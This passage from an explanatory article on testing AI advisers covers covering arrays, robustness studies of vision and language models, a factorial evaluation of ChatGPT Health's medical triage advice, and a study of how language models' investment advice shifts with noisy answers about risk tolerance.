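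A pairwise array can also miss a fault that depends on more than two factors. Suppose the adviser makes the mistake only for callers aged 75 or under who have no fever. Then the only wrong answer is in cell 1100, which is neither in the array nor among the five blood-thinner follow-ups. A strength-three array needs at least eight cells, and the half fraction above is one. It includes 1100, and a follow-up without the blood thinner would expose the mistake.

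### Do failures involve only a few factors?

The argument for small covering arrays is based on studies of how many conditions it takes to trigger a software fault. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, it takes two conditions, and testing all pairs of settings would find the fault.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compiled the available data on how many conditions must combine to trigger a software fault. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the faults in those 109, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329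 error reports from a NASA data system and found a similar pattern.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing combinations of four to six factors when strong assurance is needed, but does not claim that this finds every defect. The data also have gaps, since about two-thirds of the recalls were described too poorly to analyse and some of the browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary.

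One of the older cases was an expert system, loosely an AI adviser, that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of inputs detected over 80% of two kinds of planning fault, but only about half of the faults in the system's engine and interfaces.

It is less clear that the rule applies to language models. Kacker and Kuhn explain it partly by the number of conditions at branches in program code, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*. A program typically reaches a faulty line only if certain conditions are true, and most branches have few conditions. A language model's advice does not come from written branches, so this explanation does not apply.

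The pattern might still hold for another reason. *SPEX* (2025) finds that a small number of interactions between parts of a prompt, such as words or sentences, often determines a model's output. It reconstructs outputs from these interactions for inputs with about 1,000 parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) finds that when a large group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually interact too. If the facts of a case behave the same way, tests of two facts may show some sign of a fault that involves four.

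This evidence is only indirect because it concerns which parts of a prompt influence an answer, not how many facts it takes to produce a contradiction. A smaller group of facts could also shift the probabilities without changing the recommendation, and testers who record only the recommendation would miss that shift.

A test may leave out relevant factors. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) studied Mandelbugs, which are bugs that seem erratic because their causes are so complicated. These bugs tended to involve more interacting factors, including indirect ones such as the conditions under which the program runs. For an adviser, the indirect factors might include the wording, the order of the facts or an earlier message. A fault that seems to involve two medical facts could also depend on a third factor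 that the testers never varied.

### Two tests of combined changes

Two 2026 studies measured how several simultaneous changes affect AI systems. Neither tested advisers, and both had correct answers to compare with.

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif et al. (2026) tested four image systems and one text classifier that judged whether two questions had the same meaning. They altered the inputs, for example by blurring an image or adding typing errors, with each kind of alteration set to one of six levels of severity, including zero. Three kinds of alteration give 6³ = 216 combinations. They ran the 91 combinations that involve at most two alterations and used the results to predict accuracy on the other 125.

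If alterations acted independently, a model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers correct under three alterations would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% correct under all three together. Since alterations often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the results from one and two alterations. They report an error of less than 7% in predicting aggregate accuracy, with 60–80% fewer calls to the tested model. For one system, the error reached 10.9 percentage points among the most severe combinations of three. They acknowledge that the method can fail when three alterations interact in a way that pairs do not reveal, and suggest adding some tests of three.

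Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, reached a less reassuring result by tracking individual questions instead of average accuracy. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images. They altered each image and each question in five ways, at four strengths, to make 20 versions of each and 400 combinations of image and question.

Of the questions that passed all 40 tests of single alterations, 29% for Qwen2.5-VL and 26% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one test that combined alterations. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when the image was slightly blurred and again when a few letters of the question were changed to look like scanning errors, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made. Fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests on these questions failed, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss the inconsistencies.

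Chance and marking errors do not explain most of these failures. When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations for the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes became failures. They also checked 71 failures by hand and judged 80% clearly valid.

Testing the strongest alterations did not catch every failure either. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% still failed some milder combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. In this study, a stronger setting could put typing errors in different words rather than just adding damage to the weaker version, so passing the harder test did not imply passing the easier one.

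Wan and Wang also compared methods for using 25 tests on each question. The table shows what share of the questions with a combined failure each method found.

| How testers choose the 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that often failed in other models | 80% | 80% |

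The covering arrays treated the type and strength of each alteration as four separate factors. They did better than random choice, but many failures required a particular combination of all four factors, which a pairwise array is not designed to cover. Choosing combinations based on past failures worked best, but collecting those failures from the other models would take 327,000 to 420,000 calls. This method therefore makes sense mainly for an organisation that already has results from earlier models.

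Both studies changed the form of the input, not the facts of a case, and used models that were small by current standards. Their results still suggest that tests of one or two changes can predict average performance much better than they can rule out a failure in an individual case. A triage service needs to know about both average performance and individual failures, since a rare failure on one combination could still harm a caller.

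### Searching for failures

Random testing requires many tests when failures are rare. If one combination of inputs in a thousand exposes a fault, testers need to try about 3,000 random combinations to have a 95% chance of finding one that does. A guided search instead uses each result to choose the next test.

Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find chess positions that Leela Chess Zero evaluated differently after a rotation or reflection. The algorithm repeatedly kept the positions with the largest differences between evaluations, altered them and tested the new versions. The table compares random positions with those from the first two runs of the search. Both comparisons used a version of the engine that analysed each position more deeply than in the main test.

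| Difference in evaluation | Random positions | First search | Second search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% |

Fluri and colleagues report that guided search found up to nine times as many failures as random testing. That ratio applies to differences above 0.75, which guided search found in 0.09% of positions and random testing in 0.01%. Random testing found more differences above 0.05. This trade is sensible because the search targeted large failures, but estimating how often the engine fails in ordinary use requires a random or representative sample.

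Access to a model's internals can make the search for inconsistencies more effective. Fluri and colleagues also tested a small language model that predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only when the model had been close to undecided. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its predictions of no violation flipped.

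To apply guided search to the triage adviser, testers could begin with varied vignettes, add a worsening fact to each, and measure how far the share of urgent recommendations falls. They would keep the cases with the largest falls, change other facts in them, and repeat the test. This share is a better guide than the most common recommendation, which stays "clinic" even if the clinic rate drops from 95% to 60%.

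### Combinations that cannot occur

Some cells describe people who cannot exist, such as a caller who takes no medicines but is on a blood thinner. Others describe callers who may never reach the adviser. For example, if the service sends every caller over 75 with a fever straight to a nurse, cells 0111 and 1011 are irrelevant. But deleting them from the covering array would leave six relevant pairs untested, such as a blood thinner without a head injury.

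Adding cells 0010, 0101 and 1001 covers those six pairs and brings the total to six cells. This set happens to include the matched cells 1001 and 1101, so it exposes the faulty adviser without any follow-up. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that build such arrays automatically, including ACTS and PICT, and gives a nine-cell example for two factors with three levels and two factors with two levels, under one restriction.

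Follow-up cases need the same care. If a vignette mentions that the caller has regular blood tests because of her medicine, removing only the blood thinner leaves a confusing case. Arif and colleagues used automatic quality scores to identify unrealistic images, but found that one image could be recognisable while another with the same score was not. People therefore still have to read the cases near the boundary.

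### Repeats and false alarms

Each cell needs several runs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about machine learning in general. Repeats multiply the number of calls, so 16 cells with five wordings each and 20 answers to each wording require 1,600 calls for one model.

Testers who want average effects need fewer answers with a factorial design, because each answer counts in several comparisons. With 25 answers in each of the 16 cells, they have 200 answers with a blood thinner and 200 without, and they can use the same 400 answers for each of the other factors. Changing one factor at a time would take 200 answers in each of five cells, or 1,000 in all, for about the same precision. To confirm a fault in a single cell, testers still need enough answers to that cell and its matched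 case.

The more comparisons testers make, the more false alarms they should expect. Suppose the adviser ignores all four factors, and testers check each of the 32 matched comparisons with a 5% risk of a false alarm. On average, 1.6 comparisons will appear to show an effect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of comparisons, here 5%/32 ≈ 0.16%. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the testers would need about twice as many answers per cell. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and tests the first at 5%/32, the second at 5%/31 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), which compares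 models and prompts for writing software tests, found that 81 of 703 comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. If there were no real differences, about 35 of the 703 would be significant by chance without correction.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change a conclusion. Wan and Wang widened their confidence intervals because they compared two search orders on four models. The advantage of using past failures remained clear for both Qwen models. The estimated gain for LLaVA, an older model, was 11.1 percentage points, but the corrected interval ran from 0.1 to 22.6.

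Testers can avoid some of this loss by working in two stages. They first run many cells a few times each. They then collect fresh answers for the pairs that look suspicious and correct only for the number of pairs they retest. The second stage should exclude the first-stage answers, because the testers chose those pairs partly on the basis of chance differences in those answers.

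## What did a fully crossed test of medical triage advice find?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions and suggests how soon to see a doctor. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it a full factorial test similar to those described above for the toy adviser (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

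Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added test results, such as laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. The team then varied four more facts in each of the 60 versions.

| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Race | not stated (counted as white); Black |
| Sex | man; woman |
| Remark | none; false reassurance or false alarm, such as a friend calling the problem "nothing serious" |
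| Barrier to care | none; trouble with insurance, transport or work |

These factors make 16 cells, so the test had 60 × 16 = 960 prompts. The team gave the chatbot each prompt once, in a new conversation. The chatbot had to explain its advice, state its confidence and choose one of four letters: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours) or D (go to the emergency room now). The team instructed it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

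Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to decide which letters were correct, and they agreed closely. Thirty vignettes had one correct letter, and the other 30 were borderline, with two neighbouring letters acceptable. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed these reference answers to count errors, but could compare the chatbot's answers with one another without them.

### Missed emergencies

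The chatbot did worst on the least and most urgent of the clear cases. Its advice was too urgent in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could stay at home, though it never sent them to the emergency room. For emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The 52% comes from only four vignettes, two versions each of two scenarios. In one, a man with asthma is still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. In the other, a man with type 1 diabetes has early ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. If the 64 answers had been about 64 unrelated emergencies, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. Because they are about variations on two cases, they are weak evidence of how often the chatbot misses other emergencies.

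A journal reviewer raised this problem, and the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 answers. Combining the two sets gives a failure rate of 17%, but that figure depends just as much on which emergencies the testers chose. In the file of reviews and replies, Ramaswamy and colleagues say they ran the extra cases on 27 January, over two weeks after the main test, so the chatbot may have changed in between.

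Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness will develop. Its explanations fit this account. In the asthma case, it mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing, but then described his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Still, two scenarios are too few to establish the pattern.

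The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped users spot wrong answers. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and within a given vignette it did not predict which answers were right.

### Letters and free text

OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that the tool is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. One of the journal's reviewers had asked for open-ended answers too. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test them, but listed the forced-choice format as a limitation.

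Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompts and also rewrote the cases to read like patient messages, without changing the facts. When a model answered in free text, two LLMs converted its main recommendation into a letter.

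| Wording of the four emergency vignettes | Answer format | Answers less urgent than D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 50% |

On these cases, the more natural format produced more apparent failures. But the LLM scorers rated every free-text failure with patient-style wording as C ("within 24–48 hours"), and the advice was often more urgent than that. The models typically told the diabetic man without test results to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scorers chose C because the four-letter scale has no option for "today". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers to the patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the patient still had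 to check or report. A realistic test would have to supply that information and score the model's next response, which neither team did.

Format can also have the opposite effect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and collected 25 answers from each model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 answers when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed effects in smaller open-weight models. For the smallest, multiple choice lowered accuracy, but shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation brought it back to the free-text level, so the model was apparently responding partly to the letters.

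The 17% for newer models is not directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%. The re-test used only the reference patient, a white man with no remark and no barrier to care, for whom ChatGPT Health missed one emergency in four. Given symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient to the emergency room in only one of 16 cells, the one with the reference patient. Any change to this patient may have removed the emergency advice. Alternatively, the chatbot may give that advice about once in 16 tries whatever the cell, in which case a single emergency answer would fall on the reference patient 6% of the time. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeated answers for each cell.

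The reference answer for asthma, which three physicians based on guidelines, is open to dispute. Another physician, who reviewed answers for the re-test, did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency room. One physician's disagreement does not make the reference answer wrong, but most of the reported failures depend on that answer.

### Test results and severity

Adding test results raised the chatbot's accuracy on clear cases from 55% to 78%, but the effect depended on how serious the case was.

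| Correct advice | Scenarios | Accuracy without test results | Accuracy with test results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 4 | 5% | 66% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 89% | 97% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 68% | 86% |
| Go to the emergency room | 2 | 53% | 44% |

For a man with a sore throat, the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 answers based on symptoms alone. When the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, and a normal white cell count, all 16 answers told him to stay at home. This change is desirable because normal results can rule out something worse in a mild case like this.

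The drop in accuracy for emergencies is small enough to be chance, and accuracy moved in opposite directions in the two scenarios. Test results reduced missed emergencies from 15 of 16 to 13 for asthma but increased them from none to 5 for ketoacidosis, as Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplement. The increase is odd because the diabetic man's high ketones and acidic blood confirmed the diagnosis. In some of the wrong answers, the chatbot called his normal potassium and creatinine "reassuring".

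The physicians' answer rules out the milder advice because guidelines treat even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency. This holds even though the test results point to a mild case, while the symptoms alone could also mean a severe one. With the test results included, all six newer models sent him to the emergency room in every answer, in all four formats.

### A friend's remark

The team measured the effect of remarks by counting how often the chatbot's answer to a borderline vignette differed from its baseline answer, the one it gave before they added anything. Without a remark, 8 of 240 answers differed from baseline, compared with 32 of 240 with one. The physicians' labels determined which vignettes were borderline, but the team could count the shifts without judging which answer was right.

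The team asked each question only once, so some of these shifts must be run-to-run variation. The 240 answers without a remark give a rough idea of how many. Only 3.3% of them shifted, although differences in the patient's race, sex and barriers to care could have caused shifts, as could chance. If the baseline was the reference patient's answer, 30 of the 240 were the baseline itself and could not have shifted. Leaving them out raises the rate to 3.8%, still far below the 13.3% with a remark.

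It is less clear which way the remarks pushed the advice. Of all 40 shifts, including the 8 without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe family or friends playing down symptoms and report that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but some of the remarks were false alarms. Testers would have to separate reassuring remarks from alarming ones to find out whether reassurance makes the advice less urgent.

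The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a remark, although the counts above give a much lower figure. The odds of a shift are 32 to 208 with a remark and 8 to 232 without one, so the crude odds ratio is

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5.

The published figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which gives each vignette its own baseline tendency to shift and estimates how much a remark multiplies the odds of a shift within a single vignette. Using separate baselines greatly affects the estimate when some vignettes shift easily and others hardly ever do.

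Suppose all 40 shifts came from six of the 30 vignettes. Each vignette has eight answers with a remark and eight without, so these six have 48 of each. Their odds of a shift are 32 to 16 with a remark and 8 to 40 without, which gives an odds ratio of 10. The other 24 vignettes add 192 unshifted answers to each side and bring the crude odds ratio down to 4.5. Both ratios are correct, but the first describes only the six vignettes with shifts, and the second pools all 30. Shifts were four times as common with a remark, an increase of ten percentage points. The model's estimate of 11.7 is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

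Most of these shifts did not make the advice unsafe, since 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable by the physicians' standard. If a suspected blood clot in the leg justifies either going to the emergency room now or seeing a doctor within two days, a friend's remark can move the advice from one to the other without making it wrong. But two people with the same symptoms would then receive different care because of what a friend said. The asthma answers based on symptoms alone were nearly all the same, but almost all of them were wrong if the physicians were right.

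For clear cases that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours or an emergency room, remarks had no significant effect. Advice was too mild in 20 of 112 answers without a remark and 15 of 112 with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that strong clinical signs keep remarks from changing the chatbot's advice. However, they counted only advice that was too mild in the clear cases but any change in advice in the borderline cases, so the two results are not directly comparable.

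The re-test also gives a reason to doubt that clear cases are safe in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 cells of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the ketoacidosis patient in all eight cells without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 700 tries. For the asthma patient, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended the emergency room in five of the eight cells without a remark and two of the eight with one.

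### Race and sex

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. Among clear cases that needed at least a doctor within 24–48 hours, the advice was too mild in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The counts were also 19 for women and 16 for men. These results are compatible with a range from about 8 percentage points fewer such errors for Black patients to 14 points more, so they do not show that the chatbot treats the groups equally.

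Testing more cells would not have helped much, because race could make little difference in most of these vignettes. The advice was too mild for almost all patients with asthma and almost none in the less urgent cases. The main exception was ketoacidosis with test results, where the chatbot missed the emergency in one of eight answers for white patients and four of eight for Black patients. That vignette accounts for the whole difference between 16 and 19.

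A split at least as uneven as one against four would occur by chance about 28% of the time, and this one stands out only because someone searched the results for it. This vignette is still the obvious place to collect more answers. Running it a hundred times for each race would reveal more than adding a hundred scenarios that the chatbot always gets right. Testers should also include patients described as white. The original prompts mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so a difference might come from mentioning race at all.

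One reviewer argued more broadly that the chatbot had not really faced 960 tests if most of the variations left its answers unchanged. The 16 cells help measure the effects of the four factors, but the design still covers only 30 medical scenarios.

### Crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner that offers help and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One of the original scenarios involved a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. The chatbot's triage letter was C in all 32 answers, but the team noticed that the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message included only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

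Normal blood tests do not make someone with suicidal thoughts safer, so this result comes close to violating a hard relation, and the testers could see that without a reference answer. The difference of sixteen to zero is also far too consistent to be chance. The cause is less certain, because the added findings made the message longer and also shifted much of its content to laboratory values, and either change might have affected whatever triggers the banner.

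At a reviewer's request, the team tested five more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. With the two from the main test, that made seven scenarios and 224 answers.

| Scenario | Banner with test results | Banner without test results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal thoughts with a method, the original case | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
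| Worsening depression, wishing not to wake up | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios combined | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The table shows that the banner was usually absent, and that adding test results could make it appear or disappear. The second scenario reverses the original pattern, so test results do not simply suppress the banner.

The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, told Gizmodo that the banners were "inverted relative to clinical risk", since they appeared more reliably for patients who had not described a method. The evidence for this is thin. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers for patients with a method in mind and in 23 of 96 for those with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the banners came from a single scenario. In their reply to the reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and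 either severity or test results. OpenAI told Gizmodo that it was still working on safety updates to improve how the chatbot handles sensitive situations.

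## How much should financial advice change when one answer changes?

Invariance and monotonicity checks do not specify how far a recommendation should move when a relevant fact changes. Suppose a client says she will take average risks with her savings, and an adviser recommends putting 50% of her savings in stocks. If she had said "above-average risks" instead, the adviser would pass a monotonicity check whether it recommended 51% or 100%.

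How much the advice changes matters because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If the advice follows the answer closely, a client who feels bolder this week than last will get a different portfolio. In the preprint *Same Person, Different Advice* (October 2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues measured how different it would be, using answers that real people gave two years apart.

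### One household, two answers

The answers come from the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009 and asked both times how much financial risk they would take when investing. The four possible answers ranged from no risk to substantial risk. Of the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

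Bakshi and colleagues turned 800 of these households into vignettes. Their example is a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000, a net worth of $219,000 and $37,000 in financial assets. Each vignette had two versions, one with the household's 2007 risk answer and one with its 2009 answer, with all other facts kept at their 2007 values. Seven models recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. The table shows the average difference between the two recommendations, in percentage points. For the last column, the team gave each model the same prompt twice for 200 of the households.

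| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because most households gave the same answer twice. For the 46-year-old, a change of 30 points would move about $11,000 into or out of stocks.

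Run-to-run variation explains little of this. It was low, probably because the models had to reply with a single number. When GPT-5.2 wrote its advice freely in *AI Financial Advice*, two answers to the same client differed much more.

Other checks gave similar results. Bakshi and colleagues reworded the prompt in three ways, for instance by telling the model to act in the client's best interest, and this shifted each model's average change by no more than 2.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, and some people may really have become more cautious, so the team repeated the test with 171 people from a Swiss and German study. These people had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The average change was 11 to 18 points, about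 the same as before.

The team described each of 100 households from the 2022 survey eleven times, once for every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended stock share rose by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points per step, depending on the model, and levelled off near the highest ratings. Between the lowest and highest ratings, it rose by 48 to 72 points. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon.

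Among real households with similar finances, those one step higher on this scale hold only 0.9 percentage points more in stocks. This difference is a poor standard for advice because many people leave their portfolios unchanged for years, whatever they say about risk.

The effect of the answer also depended on age (an interaction). Each step moved the recommended share by 8.4 points for clients under 40 but only 5.2 for those aged 60 and over, because the models limited older clients' recommended stock holdings. Younger people also changed their answers more often. For both reasons, recommendations for the under-40s changed by 20 points on average, twice as much as for the older group. Poorer households also got less stable advice, but this difference mostly disappeared once the team adjusted for age, income and education.

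### How much weight one answer deserves

Some of this movement is legitimate, since a client's attitude to risk should affect the advice. To estimate how much is justified, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, a statistical method for separating what a test measures from its random error. It treats a stated answer x as the client's true attitude t plus noise e:

x = t + e.

If people answer twice and the noise is independent each time, the correlation between their two answers equals the share of the variance that comes from true attitude. This share is the answer's reliability, ρ, which was 0.47 in the survey.

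The adviser also knows the client's age, income, education and wealth, which together predict 21% of the variance in the answers. Call this share R². If the total variance is 1, then 0.47 is attitude and 0.53 is noise. The facts account for 0.21 of the attitude and none of the noise. The part of the answer that they do not predict therefore has a variance of 0.79, made up of 0.26 attitude and 0.53 noise. So when a client's answer departs from what the facts predict, the share of that departure the adviser should believe is

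λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

The best estimate of the client's attitude is m + λ(x − m), where m is the answer that the facts predict and x is the answer the client gives. Suppose answers run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), λ is 1/3, and the facts predict a 2. If the client says 3, the estimate is 2.33. If she says 2 next time, the estimate falls to 2, a drop of a third of a level, although her answer fell by a whole level. An adviser that would move the stock share by 27 percentage points for a real change of one level should therefore move it by only about 9.

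This calculation assumes that the models treated the answer as fully reliable. If they were already discounting it, the calculation would discount it twice. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the prompt saying that answers to the question are very reliable, which should make a model that had been discounting respond more strongly. Five models hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5's ordinary response was 89% of its response with the added line, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77%. With full discounting, the figure would have been 33%. Measured against the responses with the added line, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the answer's reliability justified.

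That multiple depends more on the survey respondents than on the models. Any adviser that takes every answer at face value will exceed the benchmark by a factor of about 1/λ, or 3, whether it moves the stock share by 30 points per level or by 2. The multiple therefore measures a failure to discount the answers, and we have to judge the size of the change separately.

It also falls quickly if the answers' reliability is above 0.47, as it would be if some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real. The table keeps R² at 0.21.

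| Assumed reliability | Weight on the answer (λ) | Actual change as a multiple of the justified change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 0.33 | 2.4–3.3 |
| 0.57 (six-month retest) | 0.46 | 1.8–2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4–1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1–1.5 |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.8. If a question were that reliable, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice would be statistically compatible with the benchmark, but the other six models' advice would still change too much when the answer changed.

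The benchmark rests on five assumptions:

- The answer is the client's attitude plus noise, and the noise does not depend on the attitude.
- The noise does not depend on the other facts either.
- The model's advice is a linear function of the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two answers measures their reliability.
- A model told that the answer is very reliable responds to it without any discount.

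Bakshi and colleagues cannot verify the last assumption. The multiple is too high if a model ignores the added line and keeps discounting the answer, and too low if it reads the line as an instruction to rely on the answer more than it otherwise would. The third assumption is only an approximation, because the response levels off at high ratings. The four answers may also not be equally far apart. When the team treated them as rough measures of a continuous attitude, the multiple fell to between 2.0 and 2.7.

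Bakshi and colleagues do not claim to know the right stock share for any household or that human advisers do better, and they did not measure whether following the advice would lose anyone money. They cite an experiment in which a language model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as people did. But human advisers have a different weakness. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues found in *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?* that both professional and lay advisers made recommendations that also depended on their own characteristics and portfolios.

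### Warnings and extra questions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the answer is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a warning that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The average change in advice fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the warning also moved the recommendations towards a generic middle portfolio. Clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to hold 22% of their assets in stocks, up from 4%, while those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance were advised to hold 6 to 8 percentage points less. Several models also relied more on the client's age.

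The six-month study also asked people how likely they were to make three kinds of investment, such as putting 10% of their income in a growth fund. Adding these answers reduced the average change in advice by 1.5 to 5.4 points. But it also made the advice more similar across clients, so for six of the seven models the change was no smaller relative to the differences between clients.

These questions were about particular products, and measuring the same attitude several times might work better. If one question has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n equivalent questions as nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Averaging three questions that each have a reliability of 0.47 would give a reliability of 1.41/1.94 ≈ 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues did not test such a set.

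### Asking the client

Neither remedy helps an adviser distinguish a mistaken answer from a real change of mind, so the third remedy was to ask the client which had happened. For 200 households, the team showed the models the client's previous answer and a new one, one level away. In one script, the client explained that she had misunderstood the statements and that her previous answer still held. In another, she had deliberately changed her mind. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share across the seven models, compared with a client who repeated her previous answer.

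| What the model received | New answer was a mistake | New answer was deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new answer only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The new answer, a clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning halved the response to both mistakes and genuine changes. The clarifying question removed nearly all of the response to mistakes without reducing the response to genuine changes. The remaining 1.9-point response to mistakes is about what run-to-run variation would produce. Putting the question and reply in a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the information in the reply.

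Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that this was a best case. They supplied the question, so the test does not show that a model would ask it unprompted, and the scripted client gave a clear reply. Real clients may also not know that their answer is noisy. Someone who feels cautious after a week of bad news might sincerely confirm the cautious answer, then give a bolder one a month later. A clarifying question catches mistakes that the client can recognise, but these may be only a small part of the noise.

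### Whose preference is it?

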